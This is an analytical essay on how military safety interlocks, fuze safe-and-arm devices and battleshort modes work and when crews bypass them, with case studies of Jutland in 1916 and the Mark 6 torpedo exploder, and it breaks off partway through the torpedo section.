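# Bypassing safety interlocks and controls in military systems

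## What safety interlocks do and who can bypass them

Weapons and military vehicles have many safety features, meaning devices, software limits and rules intended to prevent accidents, unauthorised use and fire on the wrong target. A bypass is any act that stops a safety feature from working while the system stays in use. A crew that disables a gun's safety catch and keeps firing has bypassed a safety feature, but taking a faulty gun out of service is not a bypass.

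The ammunition door of the M1 Abrams, the US Army's main battle tank, is a clear example of a safety feature. Most of the tank's shells sit in a compartment at the back of the turret, 34 of the 40 in the M1A1 version according to General Dynamics' *M1/IPM1/M1A1 Comparison* (1985), the manufacturer's briefing book. Sealed doors keep blast and toxic fumes away from the crew, and roof panels give way so that an explosion vents upward. The loader opens the door and takes a round, and the door snaps shut, according to the hobbyist site Military Machine. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a hit on one such compartment ignited main gun rounds. The doors contained the explosion and the crew suffered nothing worse than fume inhalation, according to the U.S. Army's *Abrams Tank Systems Lessons Learned Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). The War Zone's *Ukrainian M1 Abrams Commander Talks Tank's Major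 Vulnerabilities, Advantages In Combat* (2024) offers weaker evidence. In it, a commander whose tank took four to six drone hits praises the separation of ammunition from crew, but he mentions no ammunition fire and says he would have died without extra armour and netting.

Opening the ammunition door also adds a movement, and so time, to each reload. *Human Factors Evaluation of the M1 Combat Tank in Operational Test III* (Earl, 1984) describes how Army researchers at Fort Hood, Texas, timed ten loaders in ordinary fatigues and in chemical protective suits, with the tank standing and moving. They measured in seconds because the crew that reloads first may fire first. A crew that left the door open between rounds would save the movement but would have no barrier between itself and the shells.

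### Interlocks, rules and software limits

An interlock physically or logically blocks an action until set conditions are met, whereas the ammunition door is a barrier. The M1A1 also has an interlock, a handle marked SAFE and ARM at the loader's station. The gunner cannot fire the main gun until the loader, who works beside the breech, moves the handle to ARM.

A procedural control exists only as a rule that people must follow, such as an instruction to remove a certain pin last. Safety engineers trust it least. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, which summarises US military practice, ranks procedures and training below design changes, safety devices and warning devices, because people make mistakes and trained people leave. For the two most severe classes of hazard, a written warning cannot be the only protection without a specific waiver. According to slides from NDIA, an American defence-industry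 association, no amount of doctrine, training or warning can move a hazard into the category for eliminated hazards. Procedural controls are also the easiest to bypass, because doing so takes no tools and leaves the equipment looking the same.

A software limit is an interlock written in code that restricts what a system will do, such as how fast an engine may turn or how far a drone may fly. How hard it is to remove depends on where the code is stored. Fuze designers use memory that the running program cannot readily change. A limit in a settings menu is much easier to remove, and a single update can remove it from every vehicle in a fleet.

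### How a munition stays inert

A shell or missile must be harmless to the people who ship, store and load it, but become lethal soon after launch. The safe-and-arm device, usually part of the fuze, controls this change. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) describes the design method that engineers at the US Navy's China Lake laboratory in California developed over thirty years.

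In the mechanical version, a small, sensitive detonator sits at one end of a chain of explosives and the warhead at the other. A barrier between them stops the detonation from reaching the warhead if the detonator goes off by accident. Locks hold the barrier in place, and each lock releases only when it senses a sign that a launch has taken place. Many electronic devices have no barrier and contain only insensitive explosives, which need a very particular electrical pulse to set them off. Switches keep the firing circuit uncharged until the device detects the signs of launch.

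Much of the skill lies in choosing signs of launch or release that occur at no other time in the munition's life. The hard, sustained acceleration of a missile leaving its launcher qualifies, because truck transport and rough handling do not produce it. A signal that arises inside the weapon is a poor choice because, for example, a battery may start by accident and falsely indicate a launch. Fowler notes that bombs are harder to design for than missiles because a falling bomb offers fewer signs that are unique to release, so bomb fuzes tend to be more complex.

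US practice demands at least two independent safety features that respond to different signs, and at least one of the two must depend on something that happens after the munition starts to move or after launch. The reason is arithmetic. Before the arming sequence begins, the safety system may fail no more than once in a million opportunities. Testing cannot easily show so low a rate, since it would take about three million trials without a failure to support it at 95 per cent confidence. With two features, each needs a rate of only one in a thousand, because

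10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶,

and about three thousand clean trials will support that.

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the features fail independently. Suppose that in one case in a hundred, whatever defeats the first lock also defeats the second, perhaps because both rely on the same housing. The joint rate then rises to about eleven in a million, well over the limit. Fowler calls this a common mode failure and rates it as badly as a system that depends on one part.

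Deliberately bypassing a lock increases the risk more than having the locks share a housing. With one lock bypassed, safety depends on the other, which is allowed a one in a thousand chance of failure, a thousand times the overall limit. Yet a crew could handle a hundred such munitions, with one opportunity for failure each, and have a nine in ten chance of seeing nothing go wrong. These figures are the maximum failure rates the design allows, so a real lock may fail less often, and the crew could go even longer without seeing a failure.

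A warhead that armed as soon as it sensed a launch could kill the people who fired it, so munitions have an arming delay, the time or distance that must pass after release before they can explode. The delay should last until the munition has left what Fowler calls the safe-separation envelope, the space around the launcher in which a detonation would endanger the launcher and its crew. Designers sometimes use a shorter delay, and Fowler accepts this where a target may shoot back, weighing the danger from the weapon against the danger from an enemy who survives.

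Each added safety condition makes a warhead less likely to explode, yet the Navy wants these devices to function up to 99.5 per cent of the time. A fuze that never senses the conditions it needs stays safe. Fowler insists that such a fuze has worked as designed, but the pilot who dropped the bomb would consider it a dud.

### What a safeguard protects

The safe-separation rule protects the crew. The definition in the US fuze standard, which NDIA slides reproduce, refers to hazards "to the delivery system and its personnel". Other safeguards protect bystanders and friendly forces. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, an edition of the same standard, fuze failures are counted until safe separation or until friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection. That count does not cover civilians near the target, whose safety depends more on features that govern where a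 weapon goes and what it strikes. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023) discusses the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm together with its general standard for system safety.

Some safeguards protect command authority, meaning the power of a government or headquarters to decide whether anyone uses the weapon. The clearest example is a code lock on a nuclear missile, which is meant to stop the crew, or someone who has overpowered the crew, from using the missile without orders.

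A safeguard may also protect the equipment itself. Cut-outs stop engines that overheat, and breakers open before wiring burns. Protecting the equipment can conflict with protecting its crew. When M1A1 crews ran the system that protects them against nuclear, biological and chemical agents while swinging the turret at full speed, the combined load could stall the engine. General Dynamics changed the engine's control unit so that it briefly cut the pressure of the air bled off the engine for that system from 44 to 16 pounds per square inch. The limit protects the engine by taking air from the crew's protective system, but a stalled engine also endangers the crew. Designers have to settle such trade-offs in advance, for battles they can only guess at. A crew that bypasses a safeguard is often making the same trade-off again, knowing more than the designers about the immediate situation but less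 about the machine.

### Who permits a bypass

There are four degrees of permission to bypass an interlock. A hypothetical Abrams tank company that wants its ammunition doors open in combat can illustrate all four.

The manufacturer could supply a switch that holds the door open. Engineers can test the tank in that state because they have planned for the bypass. Battleshort, a mode that overrides certain protective shutdowns so that equipment keeps running in combat, is another designed-in bypass. If the tank has no such switch, a battalion commander could tell crews to fix the doors open. The commander is then identifiable as the person who ordered the bypass, and can also require a compensating control, a substitute safeguard such as carrying fewer shells.

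A bypass can also develop without an order. Crews fix the doors open, sergeants notice and let it pass, and after some weeks without an accident the whole company loads that way. This is a locally tolerated bypass. It develops through normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from the rules as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. The nine in ten chance that a hundred handlings will pass without incident shows why those weeks are poor evidence of safety. Finally, crews may conceal the bypass from superiors by closing the doors whenever an officer looks in. Headquarters then keeps planning as if the doors were always closed during loading, and nobody above the crew can add a substitute safeguard.

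The degrees of permission overlap. A commander who knows about a bypass and keeps silent has come close to ordering it, and one practice can pass through several degrees during a war. Permission also doesn't determine whether a bypass was wise, since a commander can order a reckless one and a crew can hide a sound repair because the paperwork would take a month.

### Autonomous weapons, human control and assurance

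An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The US directive on autonomous weapons uses nearly the same definition. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a borderline case. A system that uses machine learning to identify a target but leaves a person to decide whether to engage is not autonomous as such, though some of its functions are. She also distinguishes autonomy from automation, which is predictable and follows fixed rules, but concedes that the person at the console may not be able to tell which one is at work.

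Human control is the practical ability of people to decide on, limit and stop a weapon's use of force. Puscas describes three kinds: restricting the weapon's parameters, such as the types of target it may attack; restricting where and when it is used; and supervising it while it runs, with the means to deactivate or override it. Supervision depends on an interface that operators can use and have been trained to use. States largely agree that some human control must remain but disagree about what it consists of. Puscas also notes Schwarz's objection that the whole discussion is misleading because it treats the weapon as a tool over which its user keeps full agency, when such systems increasingly make decisions themselves.

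A safety assurance is a reasoned claim, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated configuration and use. A good record alone rarely suffices. Fowler reports that the Navy put more than 175,000 safe-and-arm devices of one family into service without a single safety failure. If each device counts as one trial, that record rules out only failure rates above about 17 in a million, at 95 per cent confidence. The rest of the confidence has to come from the design, so it lasts only as long as the design and the use stay the same. According to Fowler, engineers who add even a little more binder to an approved explosive must qualify it again, and a device that goes into a different weapon needs new tests for whatever conditions are new. A bypass also changes the configuration, usually without any tests. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* lists autonomy, artificial intelligence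 and autonomous weapon systems among the things that the Pentagon's safety process must assess.

Bypassing a safety interlock can reduce or increase human control. If a tank crew disabled the loader's handle so that the gun was always armed, the loader would no longer have a say in when it fires. An operator who switches off an automatic firing mode and engages targets manually takes that decision back from the machine. This is also a bypass if the designers relied on the automation to prevent errors, but Puscas counts manual override among the main means of keeping control. To exercise that control, however, someone who takes over in the middle of an engagement needs time, a working display and a correct idea of what the machine was doing, and may have none of them.

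## Battleshort: a bypass built in by the designers

Protective shutdowns suit peacetime better than combat. If a generator loses oil pressure during an exercise, stopping the engine saves an expensive machine, and the unit loses only an afternoon. During a missile attack, the same shutdown cuts power to the radar, and the unit may lose the radar, the generator and its own people.

Designers provide battleshort, also written battle short, for the second case. The name comes from an older practice in which crews bridged, or "shorted", the fuses of vital machines before a fight so that a blown fuse could not stop them. On a warship, crews could do this to the motors that turn and elevate the guns, using copper bars cut to fit the fuse holders. Unlike a copper bar, which removes all the protection, a modern battleshort can leave part of it in place.

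NATO's *Glossary of Terms and Definitions Concerning the Safety and Suitability for Service* (2002) defines battleshort as "the capability to bypass certain safety features in a system" so that they do not interrupt the mission. It gives two examples of such features, circuit overload protection and heat protection. The French term in the same glossary means going around safety devices and does not mention battle.

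A rough calculation shows when the trade is worth making. Suppose a fault appears while a unit may soon come under attack. Let q be the chance that the attack comes while the generator would be off, L the loss if the radar has no power at that moment, D the cost of a wrecked generator, and r the chance that the generator, if it keeps running, fails before the danger has passed. Shutting down saves the generator and costs qL on average. Running on costs at most r(D + qL), because a failure loses both the machine and the power. So running on is the better choice when

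r(D + qL) < qL.

Suppose D is 1, L is 100 and r is one half. If the chance of attack is one in ten, the expected loss is 10 from shutting down and 5.5 from running on. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 0.1 from shutting down and 0.55 from running on, so the crew should let the machine stop. If r is 1, running on is worse however likely an attack is, because the unit loses both the machine and its power. The numbers are invented, and putting lives and machines on one scale is crude, but the last case helps explain how engineers choose which protections to leave on.

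### A generator for a radar

The US Army's technical manual *TM 9-6115-669-13&P* covers a diesel generator set that powers a radar and its control station. The manual abbreviates these as RS and ECS, which match the radar set and engagement control station of the Army's Patriot air-defence missile system, so the generator is probably Patriot's. During phases of radar operation that need especially reliable power, signals in the control station normally turn battle short on automatically. Operators can also turn it on by hand, but only for short periods, to avoid damaging the generator.

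With the mode on, five kinds of fault no longer stop the generator: a battery that is not charging properly, an oil pressure fault, an overheated engine, a voltage that is too high or too low, and an overheated generator. Three others still stop it: a frequency that is too high or too low, an overload, and power flowing backwards into the set. The manual prints the last of these as "reserve power", almost certainly a slip for "reverse power", the term used in the companion manual *TM 9-6115-668-13*.

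The companion manual also describes the wiring behind the mode. Outside battle short, a serious fault trips a relay, which breaks the chain holding closed the main contactor, the heavy switch that connects the generator to its load. Battle short energises another contactor, which stops the relays for the five tolerated faults from breaking the chain. The relays for the other three faults still work, as do all the fault lights, so the crew can see that the oil pressure has gone even though the engine keeps running.

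The dividing line probably reflects how soon each fault ends the supply of usable power and what else it damages before then. Bad oil pressure or an overheated winding harms the generator, but the radar may get the minutes it needs before the machine fails. A battery that has stopped charging matters even less, because the engine is already running. Equipment may malfunction at the wrong frequency, however, and a falling frequency often means that the engine is already slowing under its load, which puts r close to 1. A severe overload may be a short circuit, and feeding it can start a fire well away from the generator. Power flows backwards when a second generator on the same line drives the first as if it were a motor, so keeping the faulty generator connected drains the healthy one.

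High voltage fits this explanation poorly, because it can destroy the electronics the generator powers, yet it is among the tolerated faults. The designers may have relied on protection inside the radar, or they may have decided that a damaged radar was better than one with no power. Overload protection is also surprising, because this generator keeps it even though it is the first example NATO gives of a protection that a battleshort bypasses. A crew therefore cannot tell from the term "battleshort" alone which protections are off.

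### A computer that runs hot

Heat poses much the same problem for computers at sea. According to *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a US Navy training text, a battle short switch bypasses the interlocks that would otherwise cut the power when a computer overheats, which may happen because of a failed part or poor cooling. Usually, only in battle does a crew need to keep an overheating computer running. Some computers have a horn that warns of the heat.

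The same text gives a reason to look for alternatives to battle short first. It describes a shipboard combat-data system that can still meet its mission with one of its four processors down. The crew can switch off a hot processor and lose little, so battle short makes most sense where there is no spare.

### When the switch itself fails

Soldiers sometimes have to improvise the override. *TM 9-6115-624-BD*, an Army manual on repairing battle damage, covers a generator that will not start because a safety circuit has tripped and the battle short switch is defective. One soldier can bypass the switch in about 15 minutes. The generator can then run, but the fault that tripped the circuit may destroy it.

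After this repair, the manual requires someone to monitor the generator carefully, because its safety circuits no longer work. The soldier must record the repair, and after the mission the unit must repair the generator by the standard procedure as soon as practicable. More generally, soldiers must check a circuit for shorts before they bypass any protective device, since the quick repair may cause more damage. The manual lists no limitations for a failed starter switch, which protects nothing.

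Monitoring is a weak compensating control, because someone under fire has other things to watch. Recording the bypass matters because a mechanic who later inherits the generator would otherwise assume that its safety circuits work. The wording "as soon as practicable" also lets a crew put off the repair while the generator is running well.

### What the standards ask of designers

NATO's glossary cites STANAG 4404, an agreement among member states on safety-critical computing in munitions, for its definition. NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) starts with strict rules for designers. When the software detects an unsafe condition, it must return the hardware to a safe state, and the design must not let anyone circumvent a detected unsafe condition.

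Battle short is an exception to that rule. Designers must identify what the mode can safely override, show by analysis that the risk is acceptable, and prevent accidental or unauthorised activation. An annex includes instructions to document each condition that the mode can override, with clear warnings, and advice to log safety violations so that engineers can study the consequences.

The requirement for authorisation is harder to apply to a mode like the generator's, which normally comes on automatically, without a decision by the crew. The authority for the bypass comes from whoever approved the design, perhaps years earlier. A crew that does not check the lamp may not know that the protections are off.

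NATO is more specific about interlocks that technicians override for tests, training or maintenance. A computer may not control such an override, and the design must prevent anyone from leaving it in place by mistake when the system returns to operational use. The annex adds that the software should verify the interlocks before normal operation resumes. The rules differ because a technician in a workshop has time to restore an interlock properly, while a battleshort has to work at once.

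American rules are more general. The current edition of MIL-STD-882E, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), covers both hardware and software, and separate Pentagon instructions determine who may accept the risk that designers cannot remove. For a battleshort, this should mean that before anyone uses the switch, an official with the right authority has accepted the risk of running without the protections. Both sets of rules can inform the same programme. The US Space and Missile Systems Center (SMC) lists the NATO guidance among the references in its own version of the American standard.

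NASA requires an operator to take at least two independent actions to override a function in its safety-critical and mission-critical software. On the Army generator, which uses relays instead of software for this, the operator turns one switch. A second action would make an accident less likely, but it would take time that a crew in need of battle short does not have.

The US Defense Department's *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook* gives an example of an override that nobody designed. A Navy programme had left a file editor in a system's software so that maintenance staff could install and test patches. Sailors discovered the editor and used it to fix problems with the system. One of their fixes also overrode a safety interlock and could have launched a weapon inadvertently. No weapon launched, but the handbook describes the potential as very high. The sailors seem to have been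 trying to get the system working, and to have overridden the interlock as a side effect.

### What makes the switch governable, and what it leaves alone

A commander can manage the generator's switch in ways that were impossible with the sailors' fix. The switch has a fixed scope, a lamp shows when the mode is on, and the fault lights show any faults that occur in the meantime. Turning the switch off restores the protections. Nobody had analysed how far the sailors' change reached, no lamp showed that it was in effect, and to reverse it someone would first have had to find out which edit had disabled the interlock.

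Even with the official switch, only procedure limits manual use to short periods, and an anxious crew can ignore that limit. Turning the mode off restores the shutdown but does not repair an engine that has already seized.

Battleshort mostly risks equipment to keep a mission going. It can also endanger people, since an overheated generator can catch fire and burn its operators, and an overheated computer may produce wrong answers before it stops, perhaps in the tracks officers use to choose targets. NATO also leaves designers to identify what a battleshort may override, so a battleshort could in principle override more than fuses and thermal cut-outs. But neither the generator's battleshort mode nor the computer's disables a check on what a weapon is aimed at, and keeping the power on would not have corrected the way Patriot batteries classified aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

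The calculation that justifies a battleshort applies poorly to such checks. An army that burns out a generator loses its own property, and its engineers can estimate the cost beforehand. A crew that overrides a check on an aircraft's identity puts the people in the aircraft at risk, and may have no good estimate of how large that risk is.

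## British battlecruisers at Jutland, 1916

Before the Battle of Jutland, British gun crews risked their whole ship by bypassing the barriers between its turrets and magazines. They did this without any limits like those that designers set for a battleshort, which puts a machine at risk.

The British and German fleets met in the North Sea, west of Denmark, on 31 May 1916. Three British battlecruisers, fast ships with heavy guns and fairly thin armour, blew up after a few hits each. *Battleship Design and Anti Flash*, a page on the Jutland 1916 website, lists 1,017 dead in Indefatigable and 2,292 in Queen Mary and Invincible, out of 6,094 British sailors killed. The three ships therefore account for 54 per cent of the British dead. Only 17 of the 3,326 men aboard them survived, according to *There Seems To Be Something Wrong With Our Bloody Ships Today* (2018), a post on the naval history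 blog Naval Gazing.

### From the magazine to the gun

Heavy guns on British ships of the period fired a shell with a separate propellant charge of cordite in silk bags. A full charge for the newer battlecruisers' 13.5-inch guns weighed 293 pounds, according to Yates's doctoral thesis, *The Jutland controversy* (1998). Each charge went from the magazine through a handling room, up a trunk that turned with the turret, and through a working chamber to the gunhouse, where the crew loaded it.

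A shell that burst in the gunhouse could ignite any cordite there, and the flash could then travel to the magazine down the route used to bring charges up. Metal cases shielded the charges until just before they went up to the gun, and flashproof doors closed off the route. The design also assumed that charges would move up only as the guns needed them, so that little cordite would lie along the way.

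Crews bypassed all of these safeguards. They stacked extra charges in the handling rooms and other spaces outside the magazines. Some historians think they only opened the charges' cases too soon, while others think they took charges out and stored them bare. Naval Gazing says crews removed most of the flashproof doors, while Jutland 1916 says they left doors open in battle.

Crews who wanted to load faster had a reason to open both the cordite cases and the magazine doors. One motive could therefore defeat both safeguards, a human form of the common mode failure that fuze designers fear.

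### Why rate of fire mattered so much

In January 1915 Vice-Admiral Sir David Beatty's battlecruisers chased a German squadron near the Dogger Bank, in the North Sea. They sank one ship, but the rest escaped. Ernle Chatfield, captain of Beatty's flagship Lion, reported afterwards that the British should have switched to rapid fire at once, "regardless of ammunition expenditure". Yates quotes him as saying that the difficulty of controlling rapid fire was nothing compared with the disadvantage of letting the enemy fire more. Shells that fell just short showed his gunners how to correct their aim, and the splashes made it harder for the enemy to aim.

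Firing faster required more ammunition. Lambert (1998), *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?*, gives the fullest account of what followed, and Wavell Room's *Reflections on the Battle of Jutland* summarises and quotes it at length. Captains, with their admirals' agreement, took on more shells and charges than the ships' designers had allowed for, and the magazines could not hold the surplus. Crews first kept the extra charges in flame-resistant boxes, but these were cumbersome and did not speed up the supply, so crews gradually began leaving charges in the open.

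Admirals had approved the extra ammunition, but the open charges look more like a locally tolerated practice, a case of normalisation of deviance. According to Wavell Room, following Lambert, however, senior officers and the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, knew of the risk and accepted it for the sake of faster fire. Yates finds that ammunition safety was poor throughout the fleet, not just among the battlecruiser crews.

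Events aboard Lion suggest that the bypass was unnecessary. When Alexander Grant joined the ship as chief gunner, he found the same habits there and brought back the old magazine rules with Chatfield's support. He then trained the magazine crews until they could send up cordite faster than the guns could fire it. This is largely Grant's own account, and he had reason to be proud of his work. The editor's summary of *The Autobiography of Chief Gunner Alexander Grant* (2024) accepts it and credits his precautions with saving the ship. But Chatfield had no authority over other captains. Beatty did, but he never imposed Grant's system on the rest of his ships.

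The emphasis on rapid fire did not produce more hits either. In the opening phase at Jutland, the Germans hit the British battlecruisers an estimated 44 times and were hit 17 times. Yates argues that the belief in rapid fire also drew the British ships closer than necessary, because it worked best at medium range. Lion's guns could reach 23,800 yards, but the ship opened fire at about 16,000, more than twenty minutes after sighting the enemy. Yates concedes that Beatty's ships may have had no uniform gunnery doctrine, and that nobody has properly explained the delay.

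### Lion's Q turret

Chatfield's log records the hit on Lion's Q turret, amidships, at 4:00 p.m. The shell blew off part of the roof and killed or wounded most of the men inside. The turret's dying commander, Major Francis Harvey of the Royal Marines, ordered his men to close the magazine doors and flood the magazine. In the din, neither Beatty nor Chatfield knew that the turret had blown up, according to Jutland 1916's *HMS Lion*, so Harvey could not wait for an order from the bridge. He received a posthumous Victoria Cross.

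John Campbell, who wrote a detailed study of the battle damage, says Grant gave the order to flood the magazine. The magazine of another turret in Lion had flooded by mistake at Dogger Bank, and Campbell says that by Jutland a flooding order needed confirmation. If he is right, one nuisance activation had added a step before the crew could use the ship's last safeguard.

After a lull, eight charges on the route between the magazine and the guns caught fire and killed more than sixty men. Naval Gazing places this a few minutes after Grant's visit to the magazine, whereas Chatfield's log records a fire around the turret at 4:28. The fire badly damaged the magazine doors, and the water behind them may be what kept the flash out. Devon Heritage's *HMS Lion* lists 99 dead for the whole ship.

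Even under Grant's rules, there was enough cordite on the route to threaten the ship. It is still unclear why the crew had not returned those charges to the magazine. Grant had also replaced all of Lion's old cordite with fresh supplies, which makes it harder to judge how much safe handling protected her. The closed doors, the flooding, the newer cordite and the damaged roof, which let some of the force escape upwards, may have helped her survive.

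Shells from the German battlecruiser Von der Tann struck Indefatigable, and she blew up. Royal Museums Greenwich's *HMS 'Indefatigable' exploding at the Battle of Jutland, 31 May 1916* gives times that place these hits two or three minutes after the one on Q turret. Queen Mary blew up later in the same phase of the battle, and Invincible after the main fleets had met.

### The Admiralty's finding and its burial

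Three senior officials examined the losses: Rear-Admiral Frederick Tudor, the Third Sea Lord, who was responsible for ships and equipment; Rear-Admiral Morgan Singer, the Director of Naval Ordnance; and Tennyson d'Eyncourt, the Director of Naval Construction. They reviewed the evidence, interviewed the few survivors and agreed that gun crews had ignored the cordite regulations in order to fire faster. Tudor called the amount of exposed cordite in the ships "enormous". According to Lambert's interpretation, quoted by Wavell Room, they concluded that each turret had become a magazine, so one hit on any turret would have destroyed the ship.

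Exposed cordite charges made an explosion more likely, but not certain. Yates records that hits put two of Tiger's turrets out of action for a time, and the ship survived. The shells may not have reached any cordite, or Tiger's crews may have left less of it exposed.

The National Archives' *Private Navy Report on the Loss of the Indefatigable 1916 (ADM 1/8477/308)* reproduces another internal judgement, which attributed the explosions to moving charges to the guns outside fireproof cases and to the number of charges usually present in the handling room, trunk, working chamber and gunhouse. These charges formed "a direct train of Cordite from the turret to the magazine". Unlike Tudor and his colleagues, the writer accused nobody of breaking a rule, and the word "usually" suggests that he was describing routine practice.

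Beatty was furious, and he and his officers insisted that crews had followed the prescribed procedures and blamed thin armour. The First Sea Lord, Admiral Sir Henry Jackson, the professional head of the navy, backed Tudor and had Beatty informed by letter that safety had come second to speed. But in December 1916 Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, who had commanded the whole British fleet at Jutland, succeeded Jackson, and Beatty took over the fleet. Jellicoe suppressed the memoranda that blamed ammunition handling and forced the Admiralty to retract the letter.

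Both sides had a stake in the explanation, since d'Eyncourt's department would be blamed for faulty armour and Beatty, Jellicoe and their officers for unsafe ammunition handling. The fleet's actions are therefore better evidence than either side's accounts. According to Naval Gazing, ships quickly began to enforce the magazine regulations and refitted their flashproof doors, which would hardly have been necessary if crews had already been following the rules.

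The suppression was also incomplete. Rear-Admiral Sir Douglas Brownrigg, the naval censor, admitted in his memoirs that news of the mishandled cordite had got past him and become public. Even so, Lambert claimed in 1998 that nobody had previously reported the Admiralty's official opinion.

### Armour, cordite and tactics

Lambert was arguing against the long-held view that inadequate armour was to blame. He noted that this was about the only point on which nearly all authorities agreed. The ships' weights give the view some support. Armour made up 3,900 of Queen Mary's 27,000 tons, compared with 5,200 of the German battlecruiser Seydlitz's 24,600 tons. In the usual version of this theory, a shell pierced the deck or side and burst in the magazine itself.

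The damage to the surviving ships makes that unlikely. German shells burst within 16 to 24 feet of first striking the structure, and they were falling at about 20 degrees. Even the longest of those paths would have taken a shell only

24 × sin 20° ≈ 8 feet

below the upper deck, well above the main magazines. The obvious objection is that ships whose magazines shells did reach would not have survived for anyone to measure. Naval Gazing replies that magazines fill only a small part of a battlecruiser, so if shells had often gone that deep, some should have turned up in the survivors' engine rooms, and none did. In the battleship Barham, fragments tore through the deck over a magazine for the smaller guns and did not ignite the powder below.

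Thicker turret armour would still have kept more shells out of the gunhouse, where the fires began, but thin armour does not explain how a fire spread from there to the magazine.

The case against the cordite is stronger. It contained nitroglycerine as well as nitrocellulose, which made it easier to ignite than the propellants of most other navies. American tests in the Second World War found that a flash just able to ignite one unit of US propellant would set off 75 units of cordite. British cordite of 1916 often contained impurities, and it became less stable with age. The battleship Vanguard blew up at anchor in 1917, probably because her cordite had decayed. The British had tested cordite before the war and thought it fairly safe, but they had never tested it in a confined space.

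Brooks (2016), a historian of naval gunnery, blames the British losses partly on British propellant fires being more likely than German ones to become magazine explosions, but he gives more attention to Beatty's tactics. Beatty went into action without the four fast battleships attached to his force, and Brooks thinks that if all ten ships had concentrated on the five German battlecruisers, Indefatigable and Queen Mary would most probably have survived. He may well be right, but Beatty's tactics affected how many hits the ships took and don't explain why so few were enough to destroy them.

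### What the Germans did after Seydlitz

Seydlitz had suffered a huge turret fire at Dogger Bank, but her magazines did not explode. According to the usual account, which Jutland 1916 repeats, the Germans learned from the fire, limited the propellant kept in turrets and redesigned their flashproof doors. At Jutland they lost no battlecruiser to a magazine explosion.

Naval Gazing rejects this story and says that German flash protection at Jutland was no better than British. It notes that the Seydlitz fire consumed 14,332 pounds of propellant, six times the 2,344 pounds in those eight charges that nearly destroyed Lion. Seydlitz survived, even though the Germans had not yet had a chance to learn from the fire. Metal casings enclosed much of each German charge, and the propellant ignited more slowly. German propellant was still not wholly safe, since the old battleship Pommern blew up at Jutland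 after a torpedo hit.

Neither account cites German orders or drawings, so how much the Germans changed remains unsettled. Comparing the two fires suggests that handling and cordite together caused the British losses. British crews had removed barriers that cordite needed more than most propellants did. Bare charges of a slower-burning propellant might have burned out inside the turret, and cordite in closed cases behind shut doors might have killed a turret's crew without destroying the ship.

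### Evidence from the wrecks

The bypass is well documented for the fleet in general by Admiralty papers, Grant's memoir and the hurried return to the rules after the battle, and Chatfield's reports explain the motive. Much less is known about the three lost ships, because nobody recorded how many cordite cases and magazine doors were open when the shells struck. Historians infer conditions aboard them from practice elsewhere in the fleet and from what nearly happened in Lion.

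In *Jutland 1916*, the marine archaeologist Innes McCartney (2012) combined dives on the wreck of Invincible with photographs and survivors' accounts. One survivor, Bryan Gasson, was in a separate compartment at the back of Q turret when a shell hit it, and he described flashes passing down to the magazines amidships. The wreck fits his account. Two turrets had stood above a shared magazine holding at least 50 tons of cordite, and the explosion threw both clear of the ship, where they lie behind the rest of the wreckage. McCartney also found unburned cordite in Q turret, which suggests that only part of the stock exploded.

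None of this shows how the crew had stored the charges. Invincible's best-preserved turret had collapsed too far for McCartney to test Lambert's theory. He tried again on the armoured cruiser Defence, which also blew up at Jutland and whose wreck is largely intact. In *The Armoured Cruiser HMS Defence*, he reports examining an ammunition hoist there that still held two shells on their way up to the guns. The hoist had caved in where its upper flash doors should have been, so he could not tell whether the doors had been open or closed.

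*Jutland 1916* states that divers on all three battlecruisers confirmed that crews had stacked cordite in the passageways below the guns. McCartney's surveys of *Invincible* and *Defence* do not support a claim this firm. Propellant scattered through a collapsed wreck may have come from a crew's illicit stack, from a charge being moved to the gun as normal, or from the magazine itself.

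## US torpedoes, 1941–43, and Argentine bombs, 1982

In the Pacific, some American submarine captains disabled the magnetic trigger in the Mark 6 exploder, the device that set off the warhead of their main weapon, the Mark 14 torpedo. They did so because the trigger, unlike the barriers that crews bypassed at Jutland, did not work, and they were largely right. The trigger was a firing device that the Navy required, not a safety feature. The case is included here because the captains overrode an engineering control, a setting that the designers had fixed, after their superiors had refused permission.

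Argentine bombs in the Falklands War of 1982 had a similar problem, but with a true safety feature, an arming delay that probably kept many of them from exploding. The failures are well documented, but there is much less evidence that Argentine crews altered the bombs.

### What the Mark 6 was for

After the First World War, navies strengthened their warships' sides against torpedoes. The Bureau of Ordnance, which designed and supplied the US Navy's weapons, wanted a torpedo that would explode beneath the keel instead, where ships had no armour. An explosion there could break a ship in two, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, so one torpedo might be enough to sink it.

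ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history, describes how the exploder worked. As the torpedo ran, water spun a small turbine, which over the first 450 yards pushed the detonator into position. This arming run protected the submarine, and disabling the magnetic trigger did not affect it. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and when the torpedo entered the disturbed area, the voltage in a coil changed. Vacuum tubes amplified the change, which released a spring-driven firing pin. If the torpedo struck the hull, the shock released the same pin. With the magnetic trigger disabled, the torpedo could explode only on impact.

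The exploder also contained an interlock. According to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*, a diaphragm locked the firing pin when the water pressure rose sharply, so that one torpedo's explosion would not set off the next. The Navy later found this interlock defective and removed it.

### Why the tests missed the faults

The Bureau tested the magnetic exploder on an old submarine in May 1926. According to the Bureau's official history, the first shot sank the target. The U.S. Naval Institute says the first shot passed underneath without exploding and a second broke the submarine in two. With one success in two trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the exploder's reliability runs from about 1 to 99 per cent. Yet the Bureau never repeated the test before the war.

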